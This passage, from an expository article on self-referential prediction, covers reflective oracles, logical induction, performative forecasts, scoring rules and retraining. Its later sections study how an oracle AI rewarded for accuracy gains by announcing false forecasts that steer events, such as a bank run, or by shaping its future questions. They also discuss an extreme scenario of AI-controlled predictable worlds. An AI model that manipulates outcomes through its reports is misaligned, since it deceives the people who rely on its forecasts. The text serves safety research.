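- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then contradict the answer by outputting 0 for yes and 1 for no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

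If q were less than one half, 1 − q would be greater than one half, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and q would be 1, a contradiction. If q were greater than one half, the oracle would always have to answer no and q would be 0, which is also a contradiction. But if q is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, so the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

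The contrarian program still outputs the opposite of whatever answer it has just received, so anyone who read that answer as a prediction of the output would be wrong every time. The oracle's answer is not wrong, because the question is about a probability, and when that probability is exactly one half, either answer is acceptable.

Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can obey these rules for all such programs at once. Theorems of this kind also show when a forecast can stay correct after it is announced.

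They then applied it to the game Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary programs that can read each other's code. If each tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes. If the second player could predict that the first would choose heads, she would choose tails, but the first player could predict that and choose tails as well.

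With a reflective oracle, each player asks which choice has the higher expected payoff and makes that choice. If the first player were slightly more likely to choose heads, the second would always choose tails, the first would then always choose tails, and so on. The only consistent result is that both choose heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Each player can predict the exact probabilities of the other's choices but still wins only half the time.

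No ordinary program that always finishes can act as a general reflective oracle. But if a limited group of programs consult the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times, a computer can find suitable answers by solving a game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that a program can also approximate some general oracles with guesses that eventually settle. However, it adds that the assumption that all the players use the same oracle is hard to justify. In Matching Pennies, the shared oracle coordinates the players' beliefs about each other.

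### A reasoner with beliefs about itself

An ordinary computer can avoid the contradiction by improving its beliefs over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities.

Standard probability theory has no room for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly give it a 10% chance.

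Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day the reasoner thinks for longer and updates the prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept making an easily described mistake, a trader could make unlimited profits from it, so a logical inductor must eventually correct such mistakes.

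A logical inductor can be given a version of the contrarian's question. For each day n, there is a statement that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on that day. The probability is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Traders would buy the share if its price were clearly below 80 cents, because it would be certain to pay, and sell it if the price were clearly above, because it would be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probabilities given to these statements converge to 80% as the days go on. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The fraction of these statements that turn out to be true also keeps returning to about 80%, so the probability is a fair one.

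The inductor also learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities. Suppose its probability for a statement is inside some range by more than a small margin. It then comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that the first probability is in that range. If the first probability is outside the range by more than the margin, it comes to assign that claim a probability near 0. The guarantee doesn't cover probabilities closer to the edge of the range, where the paradox would arise. The margin shrinks over time but never disappears.

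Similarly, its current estimates match, on average, the estimates it expects to hold later, so it never predicts that further thought will push an estimate in a particular direction. It also learns to trust its later beliefs, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that, in the formal version of this trust, it can access those beliefs only with limited precision. With exact access, the statements about 80% would cause a problem again, because learning that the later probability was 80% or more would prove such a statement false.

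The algorithm can't solve Turing's halting problem, but it can make good forecasts about it. Suppose someone can quickly write out a list of programs, all of which eventually stop. The algorithm learns to expect each new program on the list to stop, even if the program would take far too long to run. It may never become certain that a program will run forever, but it learns not to expect such programs to stop within any particular computable time.

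A computer can therefore have consistent and useful beliefs about itself, as long as some of them are uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "ultimately impractical" because it uses computing power very inefficiently and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no good bound on how long that is.

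## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike Scriven's contrarian, most people who read a forecast are not trying to prove it wrong. Drivers who hear that a traffic jam is expected take another road only to save time, but if enough of them do, the jam never forms.

A forecast is performative (older writers say "reflexive") if announcing it changes the probability of the event. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p, and the true probability then becomes f(p), where f is called the reaction function. The forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after everyone has heard it, which means f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point of f.

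### An endless chain of corrections

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts of the economy cannot be reliable, because people act on a forecast and so change the economy it describes. If the forecaster publishes a corrected forecast, people react to that one too, so it also needs correcting, and so on forever.

The chain is endless, but the corrections may shrink. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and a higher forecast persuades a few more readers to buy tickets:

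f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p

If the paper announces 30%, the true chance becomes 33%. If it announces 33% instead, the chance becomes 33.3%, and announcing 33.3% makes it 33.33%. Each correction is a tenth of the one before, so the forecasts approach one third. The editor can find this value directly by solving p = 0.3 + 0.1p, which gives p = 1/3.

An editor who ignores the reaction and announces 30% is off by only three percentage points. That error lowers the expected quadratic score by 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, from about 0.56.

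A stronger reaction changes the forecast far more. If f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, announcing 10% raises the true chance to 18%, and repeated corrections bring the forecast toward 50%, where it matches the true chance. In general, if f(p) = a + bp with slope b between 0 and 1, the self-consistent forecast is a/(1 − b), which moves further from a as b approaches 1.

### Why a correct public forecast usually exists

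The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. King and Mertens trace wide interest in the subject to him in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023).

Six years later, economists answered the claim that nobody can predict society both publicly and correctly. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied the effect of polls on elections. Both papers relied on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For a single probability, a drawing is enough:

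1. Draw a square. Mark the announced probability along the bottom edge and the resulting true probability up the left edge, both from 0 to 1.
2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Wherever f meets this line, the announced and true probabilities are equal.
3. Draw f as a curve from the left edge to the right. It starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) can't be less than 0. It ends on or below the diagonal, because f(1) can't be more than 1.
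4. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting society lie in making a correct private prediction, one that nobody announces. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find a correct public forecast, a forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. A correct public forecast might therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

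Small errors in a public forecast can also matter. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 study of a farm market in which suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. If the forecast is exactly right and the market is stable, the price swings less and less until it settles, but if the forecast is even slightly wrong, the price never reaches its equilibrium.

Another objection is that the proof treats votes as a continuous quantity, though they come in whole numbers. The real curve therefore has jumps, which are too small to matter much if a million voters each change their minds at a different point, but can be large if many people respond at the same point. The conditions of the 1954 proofs can fail even in tidy mathematical models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even a well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct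 public prediction unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, people are either "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, or "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a hermit, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, so the curve slopes downwards and, if it is continuous, meets the diagonal exactly once. If everyone is a tracker, the curve slopes upwards and may meet the diagonal several times.

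He also lets people revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement settles what everyone expects.

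### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. If the newspaper announces a 10% chance of a run, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it announces 90%, enough of them panic to make the chance 90%. The newspaper can't choose between the forecasts on accuracy alone, though the choice matters a great deal to the bank. This doesn't settle which forecast a predictor rewarded for accuracy would choose.

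The three solutions differ in what happens if the newspaper starts with another number and keeps revising it, each time publishing the probability that its last forecast produced. This depends on the slope of f, which is how many points the true probability moves for each point of change in the forecast. Differentiating f gives these slopes:

- at 10%, 1 − 1.5 × 0.40 = 0.40
- at 60%, 1 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 1.225
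- at 90%, 1 − 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.64

Near 10%, each revision cuts the remaining error to about 40% of its previous size, so the forecasts settle there. They also settle at 90%, but more slowly. Near 60%, each revision makes the error about 1.2 times as large, so any forecast that isn't exactly 60% drifts away:

| First forecast | After 1 revision | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 32% | 12% |
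| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 72% | 80% | 88% |

The 60% solution is therefore a tipping point. An editor who starts at 59% ends up near 10%, while one who starts at 61% ends up near 90%.

This assumes that readers respond to every revision as if it were the first forecast they had seen. Depositors who have already withdrawn their money may not bring it back when the newspaper prints a more optimistic forecast. The revisions are easier to imagine as calculations the editor makes before publishing anything.

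A solution is stable if the reaction function's slope there is between −1 and 1. If the absolute value of the slope is everywhere at most some constant less than 1, there is only one solution, and repeated revision converges to it from any starting point.

### A pandemic forecast that cannot be right

A reaction function with a jump may have no solution. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster announces the probability p that there will be many infections. If p is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. If p is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. So

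- f(p) = 1 if p is at most 0.5
- f(p) = 0 if p is more than 0.5

If the forecaster announces a probability of 20%, the actual probability is 100%, and if the forecaster announces 80%, it is 0%. An announcement of 50% is 50 points too low, because the actual probability is again 100%. On the drawing, the curve jumps from the top of the square to the bottom without touching the diagonal, where the announced and actual probabilities would be equal.

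Officials who respond less abruptly make a correct forecast possible. Suppose the chance that they impose distancing rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%. Between those values,

f(p) = 1 − 5(p − 0.4)

and a forecast of 50% is self-consistent. But the slope is −5, so repeated revision won't find it. A forecaster who starts at 49% revises to 55%, then to 25%, then to 100%, and from then on alternates between 0% and 100%. Solving the equation does find it, but only for a forecaster who knows how the officials will respond.

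Most forecasts that tend to defeat themselves are less troublesome because, according to *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986), at least one public prediction would still be correct. For example, a forecast of a severe traffic jam keeps too many drivers away to come true, and a forecast of an empty road attracts too many. A forecast somewhere in between keeps just enough drivers away to be correct.

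A forecaster can also answer a different question. Boeken and colleagues recommend a conditional forecast, which here would give the probability of the outcome under each policy the government might choose. They also cite Covid forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, before new restrictions could have much effect on the numbers.

### When many forecasts affect one another

A forecaster who knows f can easily find one self-consistent probability if f has no jumps. She first tries 50%. If f(0.5) is above 0.5, a solution lies between 50% and 100%; if it is below, one lies between 0% and 50%. She then repeats the test at the middle of that range, halving it each time. Twenty steps narrow the range to about one part in a million.

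An economic forecast may include hundreds of prices, wages and interest rates, each of which may respond to the forecasts of all the others. The forecaster then needs a list of numbers x for which f(x) nearly equals x. Brouwer's theorem still shows that a solution exists if f is continuous, but halving the range no longer works, because knowing that one price forecast is too low doesn't show which way to change the others.

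*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that this problem is complete for a class called PPAD, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The standard PPAD problem is like a maze with an enormous number of rooms, each with at most two doors. Someone standing in a room with one door knows that there must be another such room, because the path from her room has to end somewhere. But she may have to walk through a huge number of rooms to find it. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every maze, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

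To show that finding a fixed point is as hard as solving the maze, mathematicians build a continuous function whose fixed points lie at the ends of the corridors. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) uses such a construction to prove that, for some fixed margin of error, finding even a rough answer remains PPAD-hard as the number of quantities grows.

Like the results about travelling salesmen and cellular automata, these concern the worst case. If people react weakly, repeatedly revising the forecasts reaches the solution quickly, even with thousands of quantities. For example, if changing the forecasts always changes the outcomes by at most half as much, measured as an overall distance, each round of revision at least halves the distance to the solution. Twenty rounds then reduce it by a factor of at least a million. Hard cases arise only when strong reactions push the quantities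 in different directions.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A company usually doesn't know the reaction function of its predictions, but it may revise them repeatedly anyway. For example, a bank trains a model to predict which customers will fail to repay their loans. It charges customers with high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Some applicants also change their finances to get a better score. The bank then trains a new model on the resulting data, and using that model changes the data again.

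Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that it produces gives the same model back. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where the three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity, which limits how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit
- γ, the least curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce (a large γ means that the loss rises steeply away from the best settings)
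- β, which limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings change by one unit

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast, and retraining replaces a setting θ with μ + εθ. With μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, this is the same formula as in the concert example, and θ settles at one third.

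A weak reaction to a forecast doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model with one setting between −1 and 1, and an outcome equal to that setting times a positive constant ε. The loss is proportional to the outcome multiplied by the new setting. If the outcome is positive, the best new setting is −1, which makes the next outcome negative, so the best setting after that is 1. Unless it starts at exactly 0, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best setting from one extreme to the other.

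A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest possible error, because another model might change the world in a way that makes it easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, the stable model and the model with the lowest error are close together when the sensitivity is low.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys later extensions of these results. Retraining also settles if the company updates the model after each new customer rather than after collecting a full set of data. But most practical models don't have the bowl-shaped loss that the theorem requires. For these models, researchers can guarantee only an approximately stable model, one for which small adjustments would barely reduce the error on the data its own use produces.

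*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem itself becomes hard above Perdomo and colleagues' threshold. For several years it had been unclear whether the trouble there came from the problem or from retraining, which is a simple method. Finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, and the difficulty begins closer to 1 as the required accuracy increases. In a narrow band just above 1, better methods than retraining still work quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that beyond this band, any method needs exponentially many rounds of training in the worst case.

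Customers also change for reasons unrelated to the bank's model, such as a recession. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) describes the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from a source the model doesn't affect and the rest responds to the model. If α is always at least one half, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. But the stable model now moves as outside conditions change. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total extra error from retraining stays within a limit that grows with the total distance the stable model moves. The bank can therefore keep up with a slow change in the economy but may do badly if conditions swing from month to month.

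### How steep the reaction is in practice

To measure the slope of f, a researcher has to announce different forecasts about similar cases and compare the results. If an event happens 50% of the time after a forecast of 40% and 52% of the time after a forecast of 60%, the slope is 2/20, or 0.1.

Researchers can seldom make this comparison from ordinary records. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if all the forecasts come from one model, similar people always get similar forecasts, so nobody can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of being that kind of person. Companies are also reluctant to try many models on their customers, who may take years to respond. As a result, few researchers have run real-world experiments. Most take real data and add an invented reaction to the forecasts.

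A good record of accuracy doesn't show that a forecast had no effect on the results it is checked against. King and Mertens observe that a self-fulfilling forecast produces no error to alert anyone. For example, some police departments use software to predict where crime will be high and send extra patrols there. The officers record more crime than they would have otherwise, so the forecast looks correct even if the amount of crime hasn't changed.

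The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the forecasts themselves. In a well-known 1968 study, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test. They told the teachers that the test had identified pupils who would make remarkable progress, but they had actually picked these pupils, about 20% of the children, at random. Eight months later, these pupils had gained about 12 IQ points on average, compared with about 8 for the others, and most of the difference came from the youngest children. King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating such effects. The researchers also didn't give the teachers an exact number, so the study doesn't provide a slope.

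Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested false popularity rankings in 2008, in an online music market with 12,207 participants. Visitors could listen to and download songs by unknown bands, and could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers then reversed the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking partly came true, as most songs moved towards their false positions, but the best songs recovered in the long run. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall.

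Evidence on whether forecasts change elections is mixed. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether voters usually move towards the leader or towards the candidate who is behind. During the 2010 elections for US state governors, Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues showed some voters a poll suggesting a close race and others a poll suggesting an easy win. The voters changed their beliefs about the race but were no more likely to vote if they thought it was close. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout. But Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that showing people a candidate's probability of winning could make them less likely to vote in an online game where voting cost money. A forecast that reduces turnout can change the result only if it keeps more of one side's supporters at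 home than the other's.

In medicine, forecasts often lead directly to action. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two examples. A hospital that predicts a patient will soon have to return may arrange extra care, which prevents the return. A forecast that a patient is likely to die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely in the first case (a negative slope) and more likely in the second (a positive slope), though the patients and doctors may be the same.

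Gabriel Escobar and colleagues measured an effect of the first kind in northern California in 2020. Their automated system warned hospital staff when a patient was likely to deteriorate. They compared patients who triggered a warning with patients at hospitals that didn't yet have the system who would have triggered one. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the patients with warnings were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. At that rate, the warning and the care that followed would reduce a 20% chance of dying to about 17%. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

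These studies don't give a typical slope, and there may not be one. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, and the voters in Gerber and Hoffman's experiments hardly responded. Reactions can be much steeper where one institution acts on a forecast, as in the Covid example, or where people lose money by acting later than everyone else, as in a bank run. No experiment has measured the slope for a real bank run, and such an experiment would be hard to justify.

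## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will announce

Because a forecast of a bank run can change the outcome, the quadratic score no longer guarantees honesty, and a false forecast receives the highest score.

### Scoring the bank forecast

Let p be the announced chance of a run and q the true chance. The expected quadratic score splits into two parts:

expected score = [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)²

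The part in brackets is the score an honest forecaster would expect. It is 0.5 when the event is as likely as not, and approaches 1 as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. The second part is the penalty for misreporting. When q is fixed, the forecaster can raise her expected score only by reducing the penalty. When q = f(p), she can also raise the first part by announcing something that makes the event easier to predict.

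The table applies this to the bank-run function, whose self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The scores are calculated from that function, not taken from the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Honest score at that chance | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
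| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, though one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other probably ruins it. The predictor scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers the score by 0.006, but it makes the outcome more predictable than a forecast of 90% does, which raises it by 0.078.

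Forecasting a run scores better only because of a detail of this function. The most reassuring forecast still leaves an 8.1% chance of a run, while the most alarming one leaves a 5.4% chance of no run, so a run is slightly easier to predict. If depositors responded differently to forecasts, the best-scoring announcement could be the one that saves the bank.

The problem remains under a different proper scoring rule, though the numbers change. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. Under that rule, the predictor's best announcement is about a 97% chance of a run on the bank, and a run then follows about 94% of the time.

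### Why the best score is rarely honest

If the forecaster raises her announcement slightly, her expected quadratic score changes at the rate

4[f(p) − p] + 4f′(p)(p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term rewards accuracy, and it is zero at a self-consistent forecast. The second rewards influence. When the slope is positive, it pushes the announcement away from 50%. For the bank at 90%, the first term is zero and the second is 4 × 0.64 × 0.4, or about 1.02, so the forecaster gains by going higher.

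At the best announcement, unless that is 0% or 100%, the two terms cancel:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The error therefore equals the slope times the distance from 50%. It is zero only if the slope is zero at that point or the announcement is exactly 50%.

Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, and therefore honest, a predictor rewarded for accuracy may announce a different one. For the concert with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p, the honest forecast is 33.3%, but the best-scoring one is 31.25%, which makes the true chance 33.1%. That distortion is harmless. With the steeper function f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the honest forecast is 50%, which has the lowest possible expected score, 0.50. Announcing 0% or 100% has an expected score of 0.80, although the true chance is then 10% or 90%.

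Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule avoids this. For any such rule, and any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, they construct a reaction function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, but some false report scores higher. The reaction they construct is mild, with a slope below 1.

They also showed that such cases are typical. For a reaction function drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability is zero that the best-scoring report is self-consistent, leaving aside reports that give some outcome no chance. For it to be self-consistent, the reward for influence would have to be zero exactly where the forecast is accurate.

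Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found a similar conflict for yes-or-no questions. When the probability of an event moves towards the forecast, forecasters do best by exaggerating, as in the bank example. A confident forecast can also make the outcome less certain, for example if supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. Forecasters then do best by announcing a less extreme probability than the true one.

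### How large the error can be

For the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error on a yes-or-no question is at most the steepest slope of f times the announcement's distance from 50%. That distance is at most 50 percentage points, so if the slope never exceeds 0.1, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 5 points. For the logarithmic score, their bound is about 2.2 points. So someone who knows that people barely react to a forecast can still rely on it.

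In tests on straight-line reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1, the largest errors matched the bound exactly up to a slope of 0.5, where the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by 25 points. On steeper lines the largest error shrinks again, because the reaction function approaches the line on which every forecast comes true. Accuracy is a poor guide to safety, because at a slope of 1 the forecaster can announce 0% or 100% and be perfectly accurate while her announcement determines what happens.

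For questions with five possible outcomes, 1,000 random reaction functions were generated, and 52 were dropped because the calculation took more than two minutes. In the other 948 cases, the average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was above 0.138. The slope bound was loose here, and the position of the self-consistent forecast predicted the error somewhat better than the slope did.

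These simulations show that large errors are possible, but not that they are common in practice, because the reaction functions were invented. The published figures imply that these functions had an average steepness of about 0.56. That is far steeper than the voters' reactions in the polling experiments, though perhaps less steep than the reactions of frightened depositors would be.

### Why a better rule helps only with two outcomes

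Any differentiable proper rule for a yes-or-no question can be described by a curve G, where G(p) is the score an honest forecaster expects when the true chance is p. At the best announcement short of 0% or 100%, the error is

f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

For the quadratic score, the ratio G′/G″ is p − ½. If G(p) = e^(kp) instead, the ratio is 1/k for every p, so a large enough k makes the error arbitrarily small. With slopes up to 0.5 and k = 50, the error is at most one percentage point.

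The drawback is an absurdly wide range of stakes. With k = 50, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 72 billion times as much when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained on such a rule might forecast much worse in the range where mistakes barely affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

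The rule also doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing between honest forecasts. It gives the highest score to the self-consistent forecast with the highest probability, so for the bank it would favour a forecast of about a 90% chance of failure. That forecast would be nearly honest, and the bank would probably still fail.

This repair fails when there are three outcomes. In a yes-or-no forecast, the forecaster can only raise or lower one probability, and the rule can penalise every move away from the truth heavily enough to prevent it. In an election between A, B and C, the forecaster can also shift probability from B to C while leaving A alone. When B and C are about equally likely, the quadratic score penalises a small shift between them hardly at all. If voters respond to the shift by rallying to the favourite, A, the result becomes more predictable and the forecaster scores better than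 with an honest report. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every proper scoring rule penalises some kind of shift this weakly, and that under some reaction function the forecaster scores better by making it.

The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, but a rule that keeps errors fairly small is still possible. When the slope is small, the error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is only about 0.013 times the slope.

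### The worry about oracles

These results matter for the safety of oracles, AIs that are supposed to be safe because they only answer questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. If people trust an oracle's forecasts of share prices, they will buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast would be accurate, as with the bank.

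The extreme version of the worry is that, because human life is chaotic and hard to predict, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or controlled by an AI system. Reaching that conclusion takes much more than the theorems provide. The bank forecaster chose only between outcomes that its readers could bring about, and under any reaction function, a forecast can produce only outcomes that people's responses can cause.

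Hudson and Treutlein give another reason for doubt. People who read that their plan will end badly can drop it, which makes the forecast false. Self-consistent forecasts therefore tend to predict outcomes that look good to the people who act on them. The exceptions are cases like bank runs and falling markets, where each person has good reason to join in even though everyone ends up worse off.

An oracle could also gain by influencing what people ask it later. If it maximises its total accuracy over all future questions, it does best with a rapid stream of easy ones, and it might give a poor answer now to get them. Hudson and Treutlein therefore think safety probably requires an oracle that considers each question on its own.

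In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored the worry in a parable about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to make predictions. Its makers come to wonder whether it will manipulate people. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied by imagining a version with no special knowledge of itself. Its model of the world might include an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, but not the fact that this predictor is the machine itself.

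That would remove one route to deliberate steering, but self-fulfilling forecasts could still appear. Suppose the machine works out a story of the future and revises any part that doesn't fit the rest. The story includes a famous predictor that is always right, and people who act on its forecasts. The story fits together only if the famous predictor's forecast brings about what it describes. The machine would therefore reach a self-consistent forecast without searching for one.

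### When training rewards influence

A scoring rule shows which announcement would get the highest score. Whether training leads a model to make that announcement depends on where the outcomes come from and how the training program uses them.

Suppose first that a model learns to forecast events from a fixed record of the past. Its answers can't change events that have already happened, so honest forecasts earn the best average score. The record may contain bank runs that other people's forecasts helped to cause. The model could learn from these how forecasts influence events, but training doesn't reward it for using its own forecasts that way.

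It is uncertain what a model trained on past data will report once people read its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein describe two policies that do equally well on past data. One reports the probabilities it has calculated. The other calculates which report would score best, and the two differ only when the report affects the outcome. Suppose that announcing 80% would make the probability 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. The second policy reports 80%, which has the higher expected score, while the first doesn't favour either. Hudson and Treutlein think training may favour the first policy because it takes less calculation, but the past data can't show which policy a model has learned.

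Even a model that reports its actual forecast might be forecasting the wrong thing. It could forecast what will happen given its announcement, or what would have happened without one. The two forecasts are the same on past data.

If the model's forecasts do affect the outcomes in its training, the method of updating becomes important. One method observes whether the run happened and moves the forecast towards that result, treating the result as given. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, after a command that makes the training program treat a quantity as a constant when it works out how to adjust the model. On average, the update then follows only the first of the two terms above:

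4[f(p) − p]

The model is no longer rewarded for influencing the outcome. Its forecast settles only where f(p) = p (Treutlein and Hudson, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*). For the bank, it settles at 10% or 90%, depending on which side of the 60% tipping point it starts, and never at 100%. The model may still help to ruin the bank, but whether it does depends on where its forecast starts, not on a search for the most predictable outcome.

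Another method tries many announcements and makes the better-rewarded ones more common. If each announcement has its own effect on depositors, "100%" earns 0.892 on average and "90%" earns 0.82, so training favours "100%". Oesterheld and colleagues explain that policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, restore the incentive in this way. A program that learns the average score of each possible announcement and picks the one with the highest average also restores it.

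Engineers can also reintroduce the incentive through how they choose a training method. Suppose they try many versions of a method, all with stop-gradients, and keep whichever produces the highest total score. If some versions happen to influence events in ways that raise their scores, this selection favours them.

All of this concerns what training rewards, which may differ from what a model does. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective in new situations. The calculations also assume that the forecaster knows how people will react.

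### How developers train forecasting models

Recent work on training language models to forecast mostly uses reinforcement learning, which could reward a model for influencing what it forecasts. The outcomes used in this training prevent that.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, and in later runs on 100,000 more computer-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, which is equivalent to the quadratic score. They call the training "online" because the model saw each question once, in date order, but the outcomes were already settled.

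*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on similar data, with about 50,000 forecasting questions plus 2,000 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *AlphaBet* (2026) also learns from resolved questions, with a Brier reward. It includes a proof that a higher reward means better information and more honest reporting, assuming the model has no access to later information. Because the events are in the past, the model's forecasts can't affect the outcomes.

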